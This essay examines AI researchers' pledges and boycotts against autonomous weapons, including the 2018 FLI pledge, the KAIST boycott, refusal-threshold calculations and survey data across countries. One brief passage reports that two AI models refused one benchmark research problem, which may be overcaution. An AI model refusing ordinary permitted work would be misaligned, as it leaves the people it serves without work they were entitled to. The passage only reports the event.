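# Researcher conscience pledges across countries with different political cultures

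## What a refusal pledge is and what it needs in order to bind

A refusal pledge is a public promise by researchers not to do, or take money for, a stated kind of work. Physicists, biologists and computer scientists have made such promises, often about weapons. In artificial intelligence, the best-known pledges concern lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision for each attack. No court enforces these pledges. A pledge binds only if the work stops, slows down or changes because of it, and a long list of signatures does not show that this has happened.

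Suppose that a third of the AI researchers in one country refuse to work on an autonomous weapon. That share is not far-fetched, since Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that 31% of the researchers they surveyed would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation took up such work. The project's fate depends on how many specialists it needs and how easily the employer can find others. For a rival project in a country where nobody has signed a pledge, the main factor is whether researchers there are free to refuse at all, and governments differ a great deal in how they treat dissent, employment and travel.

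### Pledges, pauses, boycotts and calls for a ban

News coverage tends to run four kinds of statement together, although they demand very different things of the people who sign them.

- In a refusal pledge the signers commit themselves. Those who put their names to the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), organised by an American non-profit, promise to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons.
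- A moratorium is an agreed pause on a kind of research, usually until somebody has set rules for it. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain gene-splicing experiments.
- A boycott is a refusal to deal with an institution or funder until it changes course. In April 2018, as Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, recounts, fifty researchers vowed to end all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company.
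- In a call for a ban the signers ask governments or companies to stop something and commit themselves to nothing. More than 134,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

People who sign a refusal pledge, a moratorium or a boycott make a commitment they could break, while people who only call for a ban do not. Some statements ask for even less than a ban. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. None of them gave up any work by signing. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that the signers asked the US government to help build the means to pause or slow down later, but did not ask anyone to do so now.

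One document can also contain more than one kind of statement. The signers of the 2018 pledge first call on governments to pass laws against autonomous weapons and then, since such laws do not exist, promise to abstain themselves. The organisers stressed the promise. In its press release, the Future of Life Institute (2018) presented the pledge as "concrete action" after years of voicing concerns.

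### Labour, advice and shame

A pledge works most directly by withdrawing labour. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who surveyed AI activism between 2013 and 2019, attributes much of its success to high demand for a small supply of specialists, and quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind: "There aren't enough researchers to go around." The standard terms for what a dissatisfied member of an institution can do come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who called leaving "exit" and protesting from within "voice". A refusal pledge combines them, since the signer objects openly and threatens to leave, or never to join. The threat gives the objection its weight with an employer who would struggle to fill the post.

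Exit and voice can also interfere with each other. Belfield observes that many technology workers earn enough to live for a while without a salary and can move to equally well-paid jobs, but few belong to a union, and non-disclosure agreements often keep them from speaking publicly even after they leave. An engineer bound by such an agreement can resign, but the employer loses only one worker and the public learns little or nothing.

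A pledge can also work by showing politicians that experts object. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of specialists with recognised competence, shared beliefs and a common policy aim. Such a network persuades most easily when the issue is uncertain and prominent, when its members can reach decision-makers, when they act before positions have hardened, and when they agree among themselves more than their opponents do. Standing matters more than numbers, so a few dozen people whom a minister trusts may achieve more than several thousand whom no minister has heard of. A pledge can work this way even if nobody leaves the project. Belfield gives the historical example of the nuclear scientists and strategists who played a part in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. He judged in 2020 that AI researchers had achieved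 less on autonomous weapons, putting the subject firmly on the international agenda without securing a ban or blocking military research.

A pledge can also bind through shame. The signers of the 2018 pledge speak of "stigmatizing" an arms race in autonomous weapons, and the stigma is aimed largely at those who have not signed, such as graduates choosing a first job, universities considering a contract, and companies with a reputation to lose. Belfield thinks a firm that sells to the public, such as Google, is more exposed than Palantir, which depends on large clients. Shame also requires that neighbours and colleagues know what a laboratory makes. Otherwise, its staff can work there in comfort.

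### The refusal threshold

For the withdrawal of labour there is a simple calculation. Let a project need L people, and let P be the number of people able to do the work. If a share r of them refuse, (1 − r)P remain. The project stops only when this remainder is smaller than L, which gives

r > 1 − L/P.

A project that needs 1,000 people from a pool of 10,000 stops only if more than 90% refuse. If a third refuse, about 6,700 candidates remain for the 1,000 posts. A project that needs 100 people from a pool of 150 specialists is far more fragile, because it stops if more than a third refuse. If 50 refuse, only the 100 people it needs remain, and one more refusal would stop it.

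Employers, however, respond to refusals by hiring replacements, offering higher pay, applying pressure, or using AI tools. If the employer replaces or wins back half of the refusers, the project loses only one worker for every two refusals, and the specialists' threshold doubles from 33% to 67%. If instead AI tools halve the staff needed, from 100 to 50, the threshold is again 67%. If both happen, no level of refusal is enough, because even if all 150 specialists refused, the employer would fill 75 of their places and the project would need only 50.

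| Case | People needed | Pool | Refusers replaced | Refusal that stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pool | 1,000 | 10,000 | none | over 90% |
| Scarce specialists | 100 | 150 | none | over 33% |
| The same, with replacement | 100 | 150 | half | over 67% |
| The same, with AI tools | 50 | 150 | none | over 67% |
| The same, with both | 50 | 150 | half | impossible |

More generally, if AI tools cut the staff needed from L to aL, and the employer replaces a share s of the refusers, the threshold is (1 − aL/P)/(1 − s). No refusal can stop the project once s is at least aL/P. In the specialists' case, once AI has halved the staff needed, the employer has to replace only one refuser in three to reach that point.

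The refusal threshold depends on who counts as part of the pool. The estimates of AI talent that Belfield collected range from 22,400 people to 300,000. For a project of 1,000, these give thresholds of about 95.5% and 99.7%, which would make refusal look hopeless if the project could hire from the whole world. A weapons laboratory cannot, because it needs people with the right speciality, usually of the right nationality, who can get a security clearance and would consider the job. That pool may be closer to 150 than to 300,000. The formula also treats everyone in the pool as equally good, so it understates the damage when the best people refuse.

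A pledge can bind even below the threshold, because the employer may still lose months searching for replacements, pay more, or drop the part of the project that people object to most. The employer is also in a much weaker position if it must wait for new specialists to graduate than if it can hire them from a competitor right away. A doctorate in machine learning typically takes four years in Britain and six in the United States.

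### AI as replacement labour

Belfield's 2020 claim that an organisation dependent on highly skilled AI staff "cannot continue with just a skeleton crew" is much less certain now. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The expert or model planned each experiment after reading the result of the last, and a separate coding agent carried it out, within a budget of 40 hours on a single high-end processor. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem. An average model run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

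The companies' own practice supports this. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding tool. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern."

None of this measures how many people a weapons project could do without. The problems in TasteVal came ready-made, with a quick and reliable score for every attempt, whereas a weapon has to work on hardware, in bad weather, against an enemy who adapts. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although four problems are too few for a precise estimate. They also labelled 540 of the models' final submissions and found no invented component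 in any, but the human experts invented nothing either. TasteVal also doesn't test the skill of choosing what to work on. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) had six models write research proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025 and compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

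The halving of staff in the example above is therefore an assumption, though a plausible one for a project's experiments and coding. The remaining staff may be a small group who decide what to build. If a project needs ten such people and only twelve exist, three refusals stop it. AI could in this way shift the power to stop a project by refusing from many researchers to a few, whom an employer could more easily flatter, pay or threaten one by one.

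Two Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight problems in TasteVal, so Jaffe and Sherburn had to score them on seven. An employer who wants to replace unwilling staff with AI needs a model that will do the work, so either the developer must permit that work or the employer must be able to retrain the model.

### The objection about free countries

The main objection to refusal pledges is that they restrain only countries where people are free to refuse. If researchers in an open society sign, their government loses some of its best people, while researchers under a government that punishes refusal keep working. The pledge then affects only which country gets the weapon first, not whether it is built. Politicians make the same argument about pauses in general. In September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the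 Chinese won't pause," according to Axios. SEJ's *China Pushes Back On Calls For An AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that a week later, Chinese political leaders and commentators close to the government rejected American executives' calls for companies to agree on a slowdown.

The objection that a rival country will carry on regardless is strong against a pledge to withdraw labour. If a third of the researchers refuse in one country and none in the other, only the first country's project loses researchers. The objection is weaker against a pledge that works through politicians, because a government that has taken its scientists' advice can then negotiate a treaty that restrains both countries. The rival's plans may also well depend on the home project, contrary to what the objection assumes, since each government cites the other as its reason for hurrying. There is no general answer to whether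 a rival would ease off or press its advantage if the home project stopped.

Scientists under a repressive government can refuse quietly, for instance by choosing another topic or claiming to be short of time. But a quiet refusal is not a pledge, because colleagues abroad cannot see it and so cannot respond to it.

The usual reply to the objection is a conditional pledge, in which a researcher promises to refuse if foreign colleagues do the same. Such a condition removes the fear of being the only one to stop. AI companies have made a similar argument about the pace of development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement that a slowdown may become necessary and that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three American state laws on AI safety, in a text on the New York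 State Assembly's website (2026), called on all the leading laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework."

Whether a condition is enough depends on what the parties want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building the weapon whatever the other side does, so a promise to match the other's restraint is worth keeping only if cheating would be detected in time for the other side to respond. Restraint is easier to secure if both sides prefer it to winning and only distrust stands in the way. If joint restraint is worth B to a researcher, compared with carrying on, and refusing alone leaves them worse off by C, refusal is worthwhile when the chance that the others keep their word exceeds C/(B + C). If refusing alone is three times as bad as joint restraint is good, the researcher must be more than 75% sure that the others will keep their word.

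Secrecy makes it very hard to be sure that scientists who publicly sign a refusal pledge are keeping it. Military laboratories do not publish staff lists, and a signer may join one under an order that forbids any mention of it. Even an honest signer may break the pledge unknowingly, since someone who improves a program for recognising vehicles in photographs may never learn who uses it. Outsiders can watch for indirect signs, such as a specialist who stops publishing or attending conferences, but people also stop publishing because they have joined a company or fallen ill. AI tools probably make violations harder to detect, because a project that needs fewer staff leaves fewer such signs and has fewer people who might talk.

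The people who draft these statements know about the problem. The signers of the 2018 pledge warned that the international community lacked the technical tools and governance systems to manage an arms race in autonomous weapons. Eight years later, *Pacing the Frontier* said that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of AI deliberately (quoted in Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signers argue that no company or country can slow things down alone.

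### Five questions to ask of every case

If the objection rests on the freedom to refuse, five questions help break that freedom into parts. Each question has a counterpart in UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), which the agency's General Conference adopted in November 2017.

1. Can scientists organise without state approval? The recommendation is that governments accept unions, professional associations and learned societies as wholly legitimate. Where they do not, nobody can safely collect signatures, or even find out how many colleagues would sign.
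2. Can they object in public? Researchers should be free to speak about the ethical value of a project and to report their concerns.
3. Can they quit and keep a career? They should have the right to withdraw from certain projects "if their conscience so dictates," including work with both civilian and military uses. Employers should protect them from retribution, and governments should make it easy to move between public, private and university posts.
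4. Can they leave the country? Governments should facilitate researchers' travel in and out. Some do the reverse by means of exit bans, orders that forbid a person to leave, and China has restricted the travel of some of its AI researchers.
5. Can they find other funding? Governments should promote research paid for by public, private and non-profit sources. A refuser whose field has only one paymaster will sooner or later have to go back to it.

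The first two questions concern voice and the other three concern exit. They also bear on the refusal threshold, because the freedom to organise and object helps determine what share of the pool will refuse, and the freedom to move and find money helps determine how many refusers the employer can win back. A country may allow one and not the other. Scientists who can resign but not organise will leave one by one, without knowing whether anyone else has left.

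UNESCO's text is a recommendation, so no government has to obey it. Employers may even depart from its list of rights if they specify the cases "as explicitly and narrowly as possible." The text is still useful here for comparing an American company, a Soviet institute and a Japanese university, because its standards are meant to apply to researchers everywhere, with a check every four years (LSE, 2020).

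The answers make up a political culture, meaning here the rules and habits that decide whether a scientist may organise, object, quit and leave. They describe institutions, not national character, and they can change within a few years, faster than a people becomes braver or more timid. According to the Academic Freedom Index (2026), which covers 179 countries and territories, academic freedom had declined substantially in 50 countries over ten years and improved in nine. Universities in the United States scored 3.3 for institutional autonomy in 2019, which was high by international standards. State-level measures began to lower the score in 2020, and the Volkswagen Foundation attributes a later sharp drop within a single year mostly to coercion by the federal government. The answers can also differ within one country. For example, a tenured professor can explain to a newspaper why the work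 is wrong without losing their job, but an engineer with a security clearance can't.

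## The 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons and the boycott of a Korean university

AI researchers spent three years asking governments to act on autonomous weapons before making a pledge of their own. The *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) recounts that thousands of them called in July 2015 for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. In August 2017, more than a hundred founders of AI and robotics companies sent the United Nations a similar letter. The UN opened formal talks that November under a weapons convention whose members decide by consensus, so a few unwilling governments can hold up an agreement. Some of the same researchers began the boycott of KAIST in April 2018, and the pledge followed three months later.

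Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, announced the pledge against autonomous weapons on 18 July 2018 at a large AI conference in Stockholm. *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), published by DSIAC, a US Defense Department information service, noted that those involved had never before promised individually not to develop such weapons. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) reported that over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed at the launch. By August 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed 5,218 signatures.

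### What a signer promises

Signers promise not to take part in or support lethal autonomous weapons, including their development and trade. A signer who develops no weapons would therefore still break the promise by selling one. Investing in a company that makes them would arguably break it too, but the text does not define "support".

The pledge also leaves unclear how much human supervision would exempt a weapon. It covers weapons "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". The launch statement, as Conn gives it, describes them as weapons for which no person makes the final decision to authorise lethal force. It explicitly excludes today's drones, which people control, and systems that only defend against other weapons. A drone might pick out a vehicle and attack it unless a supervisor presses a button within ten seconds. Under the launch statement, this is a lethal autonomous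 weapon because nobody authorises the strike. But a signer could argue that the pledge's own wording does not cover it, because a human is able to intervene. A signer could also help to build a drone that waits for approval, and the army that buys it could later switch off the approval step.

The pledge warns that autonomous weapons could become instruments of oppression, "especially when linked to surveillance and data systems", but it does not bar signers from building surveillance systems.

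The pledge is harder to apply to published research, because a signer whose published method ends up in a weapon has not developed that weapon in any ordinary sense. The pledge does not require signers to withhold results, restrict who may use their software, or find out who uses it. This is a large gap in a field where researchers publish so much of their work, but a stricter pledge would have kept many academics from signing.

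The text provides for no monitoring and no penalty. The Future of Life Institute explains on its site how it verifies that a person really signed, which a link to a public declaration can confirm, but this verification does not cover whether the person keeps the promise.

### Who is on the list

The published list gives no totals by country, so the figures below come from a hand count of the list as of November 2025. The count assigned a signer to a place only if the entry named an employer or location there. The rates use each place's 2018 population. In 2018, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, named the United States, Britain, Russia, Israel and France as opponents of a ban. The Future of Life Institute lists 30 governments in favour.

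| Place | Individual signers | Per 10 million people | Government's position on a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | about 130 | 20 | opposed |
| United States | about 300 | 9 | opposed |
| Hong Kong | 4 | 5 | no separate vote |
| Israel | 3 | 3 | opposed |
| South Korea | 5 | 1 | not among the 30 in favour |
| Russia | about 9 | 0.6 | opposed |
| Mainland China | about 6 | 0.04 | in favour, narrowly defined |

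These numbers are rough. Most signers name no country, so the true figures are higher for every country. The American and British rows leave out about 40 people at Google and 30 at DeepMind, and a Chinese researcher at an American university counts as American. The form requires only a name, so the signers include people who aren't AI researchers, such as a baker, a welder and a ballet dancer, and several professors appear twice.

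The organisations' countries are even harder to identify, because few of the 262 entries mention one. The universities that signed as institutions include University College London, NOVA in Lisbon and La Trobe in Australia, but none in China, Russia, Israel or South Korea. The AI societies of Italy, Sweden, Portugal, Canada and Poland signed, but no Chinese, Korean or Israeli counterpart did. Russian signatories include the iPavlov project and Promobot, a maker of service robots whose two founders also signed as individuals.

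Even a generous correction would leave a very wide gap in signing rates between Britain and mainland China. Fear of the authorities may well explain the low rates in China and Russia, but it doesn't explain those in Israel and South Korea, where professors can sign such a text without asking anyone and the rates are still a small fraction of the British one. The organisers worked in English, through a conference in Sweden and European and American networks, so many researchers elsewhere may never have received an invitation. Israelis and South Koreans also live next to armed enemies, and some may disagree with the pledge. A small number of signatories from a country is therefore weak evidence of repression there.

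Very few signers name an employer that might build such weapons. One names an arms maker, the French company Thales. About ten more name armed forces or defence bodies, including a scientist at the Swedish defence research agency and an intern at a US naval warfare centre, but the list doesn't show whether any of them works on weapons. Together they make up about 0.2% of the signatures. The real share may be higher, because employees of arms companies have good reason to leave out their employer's name, but the pledge withdraws almost no labour from existing projects. If it withdraws any labour at all, it is that of people whom a weapons project might later want to recruit, so the 70 or so signers at Google and DeepMind matter more than the one at Thales.

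### What China endorsed

The four governments at odds with the pledge in the table include the two whose researchers signed most, and the one government in favour has the fewest signers for its population. China's support, however, was for a ban on something much narrower than the weapons in the pledge. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, sets out the position that the Chinese delegation took at the UN talks in April 2018. It wanted to ban the *use* of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which leaves a country free to develop, build and store them. It also listed five characteristics of such a weapon:

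1. It is lethal.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out the task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. Its effects are indiscriminate, whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Kania points out that no military seems to want a weapon that its own operators cannot stop. A weapon with indiscriminate effects would also violate the existing law of war, which requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians. A missile might circle over an area, choose a vehicle and attack it without further orders, but turn back if its operator recalls it. The 2018 pledge bars its signers from working on such a missile, but the Chinese definition does not count it as fully autonomous because its operator can stop it.

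The American definition is much closer to the pledge. The Pentagon's directive covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The United States thus opposed a ban on roughly the weapons the signers had in mind, while China endorsed a ban on weapons that hardly anyone planned to build. In October 2019 the Chinese delegation went further and called a binding treaty on fully autonomous lethal weapons necessary. Meanwhile, as Kania documents, China's arms industry and some of its universities were working on missiles, ships and submarines with growing autonomy. As of 2020, she had found no direct evidence that the Chinese military had formally fielded a weapon that fully met its own definition of an "AI weapon".

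The government's endorsement therefore protects a Chinese researcher who signs less than it seems to, because the researcher would be promising to stay away from weapons that Beijing has kept itself free to build. The six who signed anyway include Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhi-Hua Zhou, a professor at Nanjing University, signed the letter against KAIST in the spring but isn't listed among the pledge's signatories. He may have had any number of reasons, and one case doesn't establish a pattern, but it is presumably easier to object to a laboratory in South Korea than to rule out work for one's own government.

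### The signers since 2018

The list gives signers' occupations at the time they signed, and the pledge does not track what they did afterward. Some of the best-known signers now have much closer ties to armed forces. Google DeepMind was still first on the list of organisations in November 2025, nine months after its parent company, Google, dropped its own promise not to build AI for weapons. Google never signed the pledge, and the text does not bind the parent companies of signers, so the change did not break the pledge. But it made DeepMind's promise harder to keep, because Google can sell DeepMind's general-purpose models to customers whose projects the models' developers never see.

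Elon Musk signed as the head of SpaceX and Tesla. SpaceX launches satellites for the American military, and in July 2025 Musk's AI company xAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Rick Smith signed as chief executive of Axon, which sells the Taser stun gun to police forces. None of this business in itself breaches the pledge. The pledge concerns lethal weapons, which excludes the Taser, and satellites and office software do not choose targets. Outsiders cannot check whether any of the classified work goes further. A signer can thus run a company with large military contracts without breaking the terms of the pledge, which most of the other signers probably did not imagine in 2018.

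The pledge has been much easier to keep for academics such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, because their livelihoods do not depend on weapons contracts.

### Five days in April

The boycott of KAIST involved about a hundredth as many people as the pledge and had a visible result within hours. On 20 February 2018, the university and Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company, opened a joint Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence. *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (Park, 2018) reports that a press release announced their entry into the global competition to develop autonomous arms, and that Hanwha's chief executive spoke of combining AI with existing weapons systems. According to Fortune (2018), local media expected software for AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the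 end of the year.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales who later helped organise the pledge, began asking KAIST for an explanation in early March but got no satisfactory answer for a month. On 4 April, more than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces it. The signers said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to any research project involving it until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

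KAIST replied within hours, Verdict reported. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, denied any intention to develop lethal autonomous weapons and promised, in the letter's words, to do no research on autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Walsh at first told Times Higher Education that the reply had left "some questions unanswered" and that he would consult the other signers (*Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, 2018). All 56 signers called off the boycott on 9 April, the day the next UN meeting on autonomous weapons began, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

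One day of publicity had achieved much more than a month of private questions. KAIST could hardly have lost a joint project to the boycott in five days, so it was reacting to the embarrassment and the prospect of lasting isolation.

### Whether the research changed

There is little sign that it did. Walsh had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. Park lists the centre's four main tasks: navigation for an unmanned submarine, a command system, a system for training pilots, and object tracking. These look like the same four projects described in more peaceful terms. None of them has to lead to an autonomous weapon, but a weapon that finds its own targets at sea would need at least the navigation and the tracking.

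On 5 April, the day after the letter, KAIST said that it would continue its cooperation with Hanwha and its defence research. The month before, it had signed an agreement with the South Korean army on advanced combat systems. But it quickly removed the news of the opening ceremony from its website and, as Park noticed, began to present Hanwha Systems as a mere "IT firm".

A more charitable reading is that KAIST had never planned autonomous weapons and that its first press release exaggerated. In that case, the boycott had no weapons project to stop and corrected only the university's publicity. On either reading, nobody has shown that a project ended, paused or changed direction, so the boycott does not count as binding here. It did produce a public commitment that journalists, students and foreign partners could later hold the university to, which Walsh's private letters had not obtained.

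The commitment has two weak points. First, neither side defined its phrase "meaningful human control". IFLScience reports that Walsh doubted whether people could keep such control over an autonomous submarine on an underwater mission, where radio signals barely reach. Second, the president could speak only for KAIST. Shin described the university's part in the centre as educating researchers and giving advice, but the people it trained and the algorithms it helped to develop could go on to Hanwha, which had made no such commitment. According to the boycott's organisers, Hanwha already built the SGR-A1, a sentry robot that they described as fully autonomous. They also objected to the company's cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller ones, although Hanwha Systems replied that its parent company made those.

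### Why KAIST gave way

An institution will usually concede when a boycott would hurt it more than the concession would. KAIST had to give up very little, because the letter asked for an assurance, which the university could give while keeping the centre, the partner and all four projects. If the signers had demanded that it close the centre, KAIST would probably have refused, since it said the next day that the defence work would go on.

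The boycott, by contrast, threatened the joint papers, visiting scholars and conference invitations that a research university like KAIST depends on. The *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* reports that the university had 60 AI professors and placed 46th in one world ranking. The signers included some of the people whose invitations matter most, so a young KAIST professor who wanted to spend a year in Montreal or Berkeley had reason to worry.

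The boycott's signers risked very little. Of the five freedoms a refuser may need, they used only two, the freedom to organise and the freedom to object in public. None of them had to quit a job, leave a country or find other funding, because they were refusing to deal with somebody else's employer. A researcher inside the centre who wanted to refuse would have been in a different position, working at a state-run university on a project tied to national defence, with one company as partner. Only one signer of the 2018 pledge lists KAIST as an employer.

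This also means that a boycott can affect an institution in a country whose own researchers are unable to protest, provided that the institution depends on foreigners. A military laboratory doesn't depend on them, because it hires citizens with security clearances, publishes little, receives few foreign guests and is funded from the defence budget. It would lose nothing if 56 professors promised never to visit. The assurance would also be much harder for it to give, since building the weapon may be the reason it exists. An arms company is in much the same position, and the letter of April 2018 contained no demand of Hanwha.

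## What AI researchers in different countries say they would refuse

The signatures on the 2018 pledge show which researchers were willing to make a public promise, but not how many others would refuse if their own employer took up weapons work. In a survey, both signers and non-signers can answer that question. But they can say they would refuse without having to do so, and the surveys below reached very few researchers in the countries where refusing is most dangerous.

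### What conference authors said in 2019

The most detailed answers date from the autumn of 2019, when Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Each person judged whether researchers in the country where they worked should develop two military applications of AI for that country's own military or intelligence agencies. The two were chosen at random from lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and software that helps an army store and move its supplies. The survey defined the weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a person has switched them on, which is close to the wording of the 2018 pledge.

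Of the 306 people who answered about autonomous weapons, 58% strongly opposed working on them and another 16% somewhat opposed it. Only 22 people supported it, two of them strongly. On surveillance, 41% were against and 28% in favour. On logistics, supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one, and only 6% were strongly opposed. Most of these researchers thus objected to autonomous weapons but not to helping an army in general, so a pledge against all military work would have appealed to far fewer of them than one against autonomous weapons.

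People who opposed a use could then choose from a list several actions they would take if their own organisation adopted it. The table shows the percentage choosing each action out of everyone who judged that use, including those who did not oppose it.

| Action | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid working on the project | 55% | 29% | 10% |
| Raise concerns with a superior | 51% | 29% | 9% |
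| Sign a petition | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 31% | 11% | 2% |
| Join a public protest | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| Speak out publicly under their own name | 25% | 14% | 4% or less |

More of these researchers would resign over weapons work, or threaten to, than would speak out publicly against it (Hirschman's "exit" and "voice"). This may be because an AI researcher in 2019 could find another job more easily than recover from a publicized dispute with an employer. On surveillance, slightly more would speak out than would resign or threaten to.

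The 31% is about 95 people, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. A 31% refusal rate is just below the 33% threshold for scarce specialists and far below the 90% threshold for a large pool. Some of the 31% would only threaten to resign, so the share of labour withdrawn would be smaller.

On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), academics averaged −1.31 on weapons and industry researchers averaged −1.29. Industry researchers were more opposed to surveillance than academics were. This counts against the idea that industry researchers care less about these issues, at least among those who publish at academic conferences.

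### Where the respondents had studied

Zhang and colleagues also broke down the views on military work by the country or region where people took their first degree. They didn't do this for the actions, so there are no Chinese or American figures to compare with the 31%. The table shows some of these averages alongside the same groups' trust in governments and companies to develop AI in the public interest. Trust runs from 0 (none at all) to 3 (a great deal).

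| Average answer | First degree in the US | First degree in China | First degree in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on autonomous weapons (−2 to 2) | −1.24 | −0.89 | −1.46 |
| Work on surveillance (−2 to 2) | −0.34 | 0.21 | −0.52 |
| Work on military logistics (−2 to 2) | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Trust in the Chinese government (0 to 3) | 0.14 | 1.30 | 0.25 |
| Trust in the US government (0 to 3) | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
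| Trust in Tencent (0 to 3) | 0.54 | 1.59 | 0.54 |
| Trust in Microsoft (0 to 3) | 1.38 | 1.90 | 1.30 |

All three groups opposed work on autonomous weapons. Graduates of Chinese universities were 0.35 points less opposed than graduates of American ones, but the margin of error is about 0.45, so chance could explain the difference. The 0.57-point gap between graduates of Chinese and European universities is harder to attribute to chance. Graduates of Chinese universities were less supportive of military logistics work than graduates of American ones, so they were not consistently more supportive of military work.

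Chinese and American graduates differed much more sharply in trust. Their average trust in the Chinese government differed by 1.16 points, on a shorter scale and with a margin of error of about a third of a point. Chinese graduates' trust in the three Chinese companies in the survey (Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba) averaged 1.29, compared with 0.46 for American graduates. Chinese graduates also trusted Western companies more than the Americans did, averaging 1.56 to the Americans' 1.16. These averages come from small groups, one of only 14 people, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

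The comparison is seriously limited because respondents who took their first degree in China did not necessarily work there. About 39% of respondents had taken their first degree in Asia, but only 12% worked there. The weapons question also asked about the country where the respondent worked, so a Peking University graduate employed in Pittsburgh was judging weapons for the American military. That answer is weak evidence of what the same person would think of a Chinese weapon, let alone of what former classmates in Beijing would do. Those who left may also have already differed from those who stayed.

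Zhang and colleagues asked survey respondents who worked in the United States or China about their trust in the two countries' militaries. Only ten of the 126 answers came from people doing research in China, so the main results leave those ten out.

### Military money without the weapon

Two other surveys dealt with military work more broadly. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) is named after reasons respondents gave for taking and for declining Pentagon work. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at companies in six American cities between March and May 2020 and received 160 responses. Of the 140 who said how they felt about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral,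 and less than a quarter were negative.

The two surveys measured different things, so this finding need not contradict the 2019 results. Aiken and colleagues asked about Pentagon money in general, and the battlefield example in their experiment was augmented-reality headsets for soldiers. They did not ask whether respondents would build a weapon that fires on its own. The samples also differed, since one consisted of people who publish research and the other largely of engineers and data analysts at big companies. Together, the surveys suggest that an American AI worker in 2020 might well have accepted a military contract but refused to work on a particular weapon.

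Aiken and colleagues also found that respondents with high political trust were more positive about Pentagon work than those with little or none. If trust in the state makes people more willing to work for its armed forces, and researchers educated in different countries trust different states, they could hold similar opinions about autonomous weapons and still make different decisions when a government asks for help. The evidence that trust has this effect comes from a small American sample, and nobody has shown that it holds in China.

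*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger and more recent survey, but one that did not ask respondents what they would refuse to do. The team invited 99,516 people who had written AI-related preprints to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey; about 5.3% finished it. Respondents named 92 countries of work, with 25% in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. Roughly 300 respondents were therefore in China, many times the number behind any of the 2019 averages, and perhaps a hundred were in India. However, the survey was in English only.

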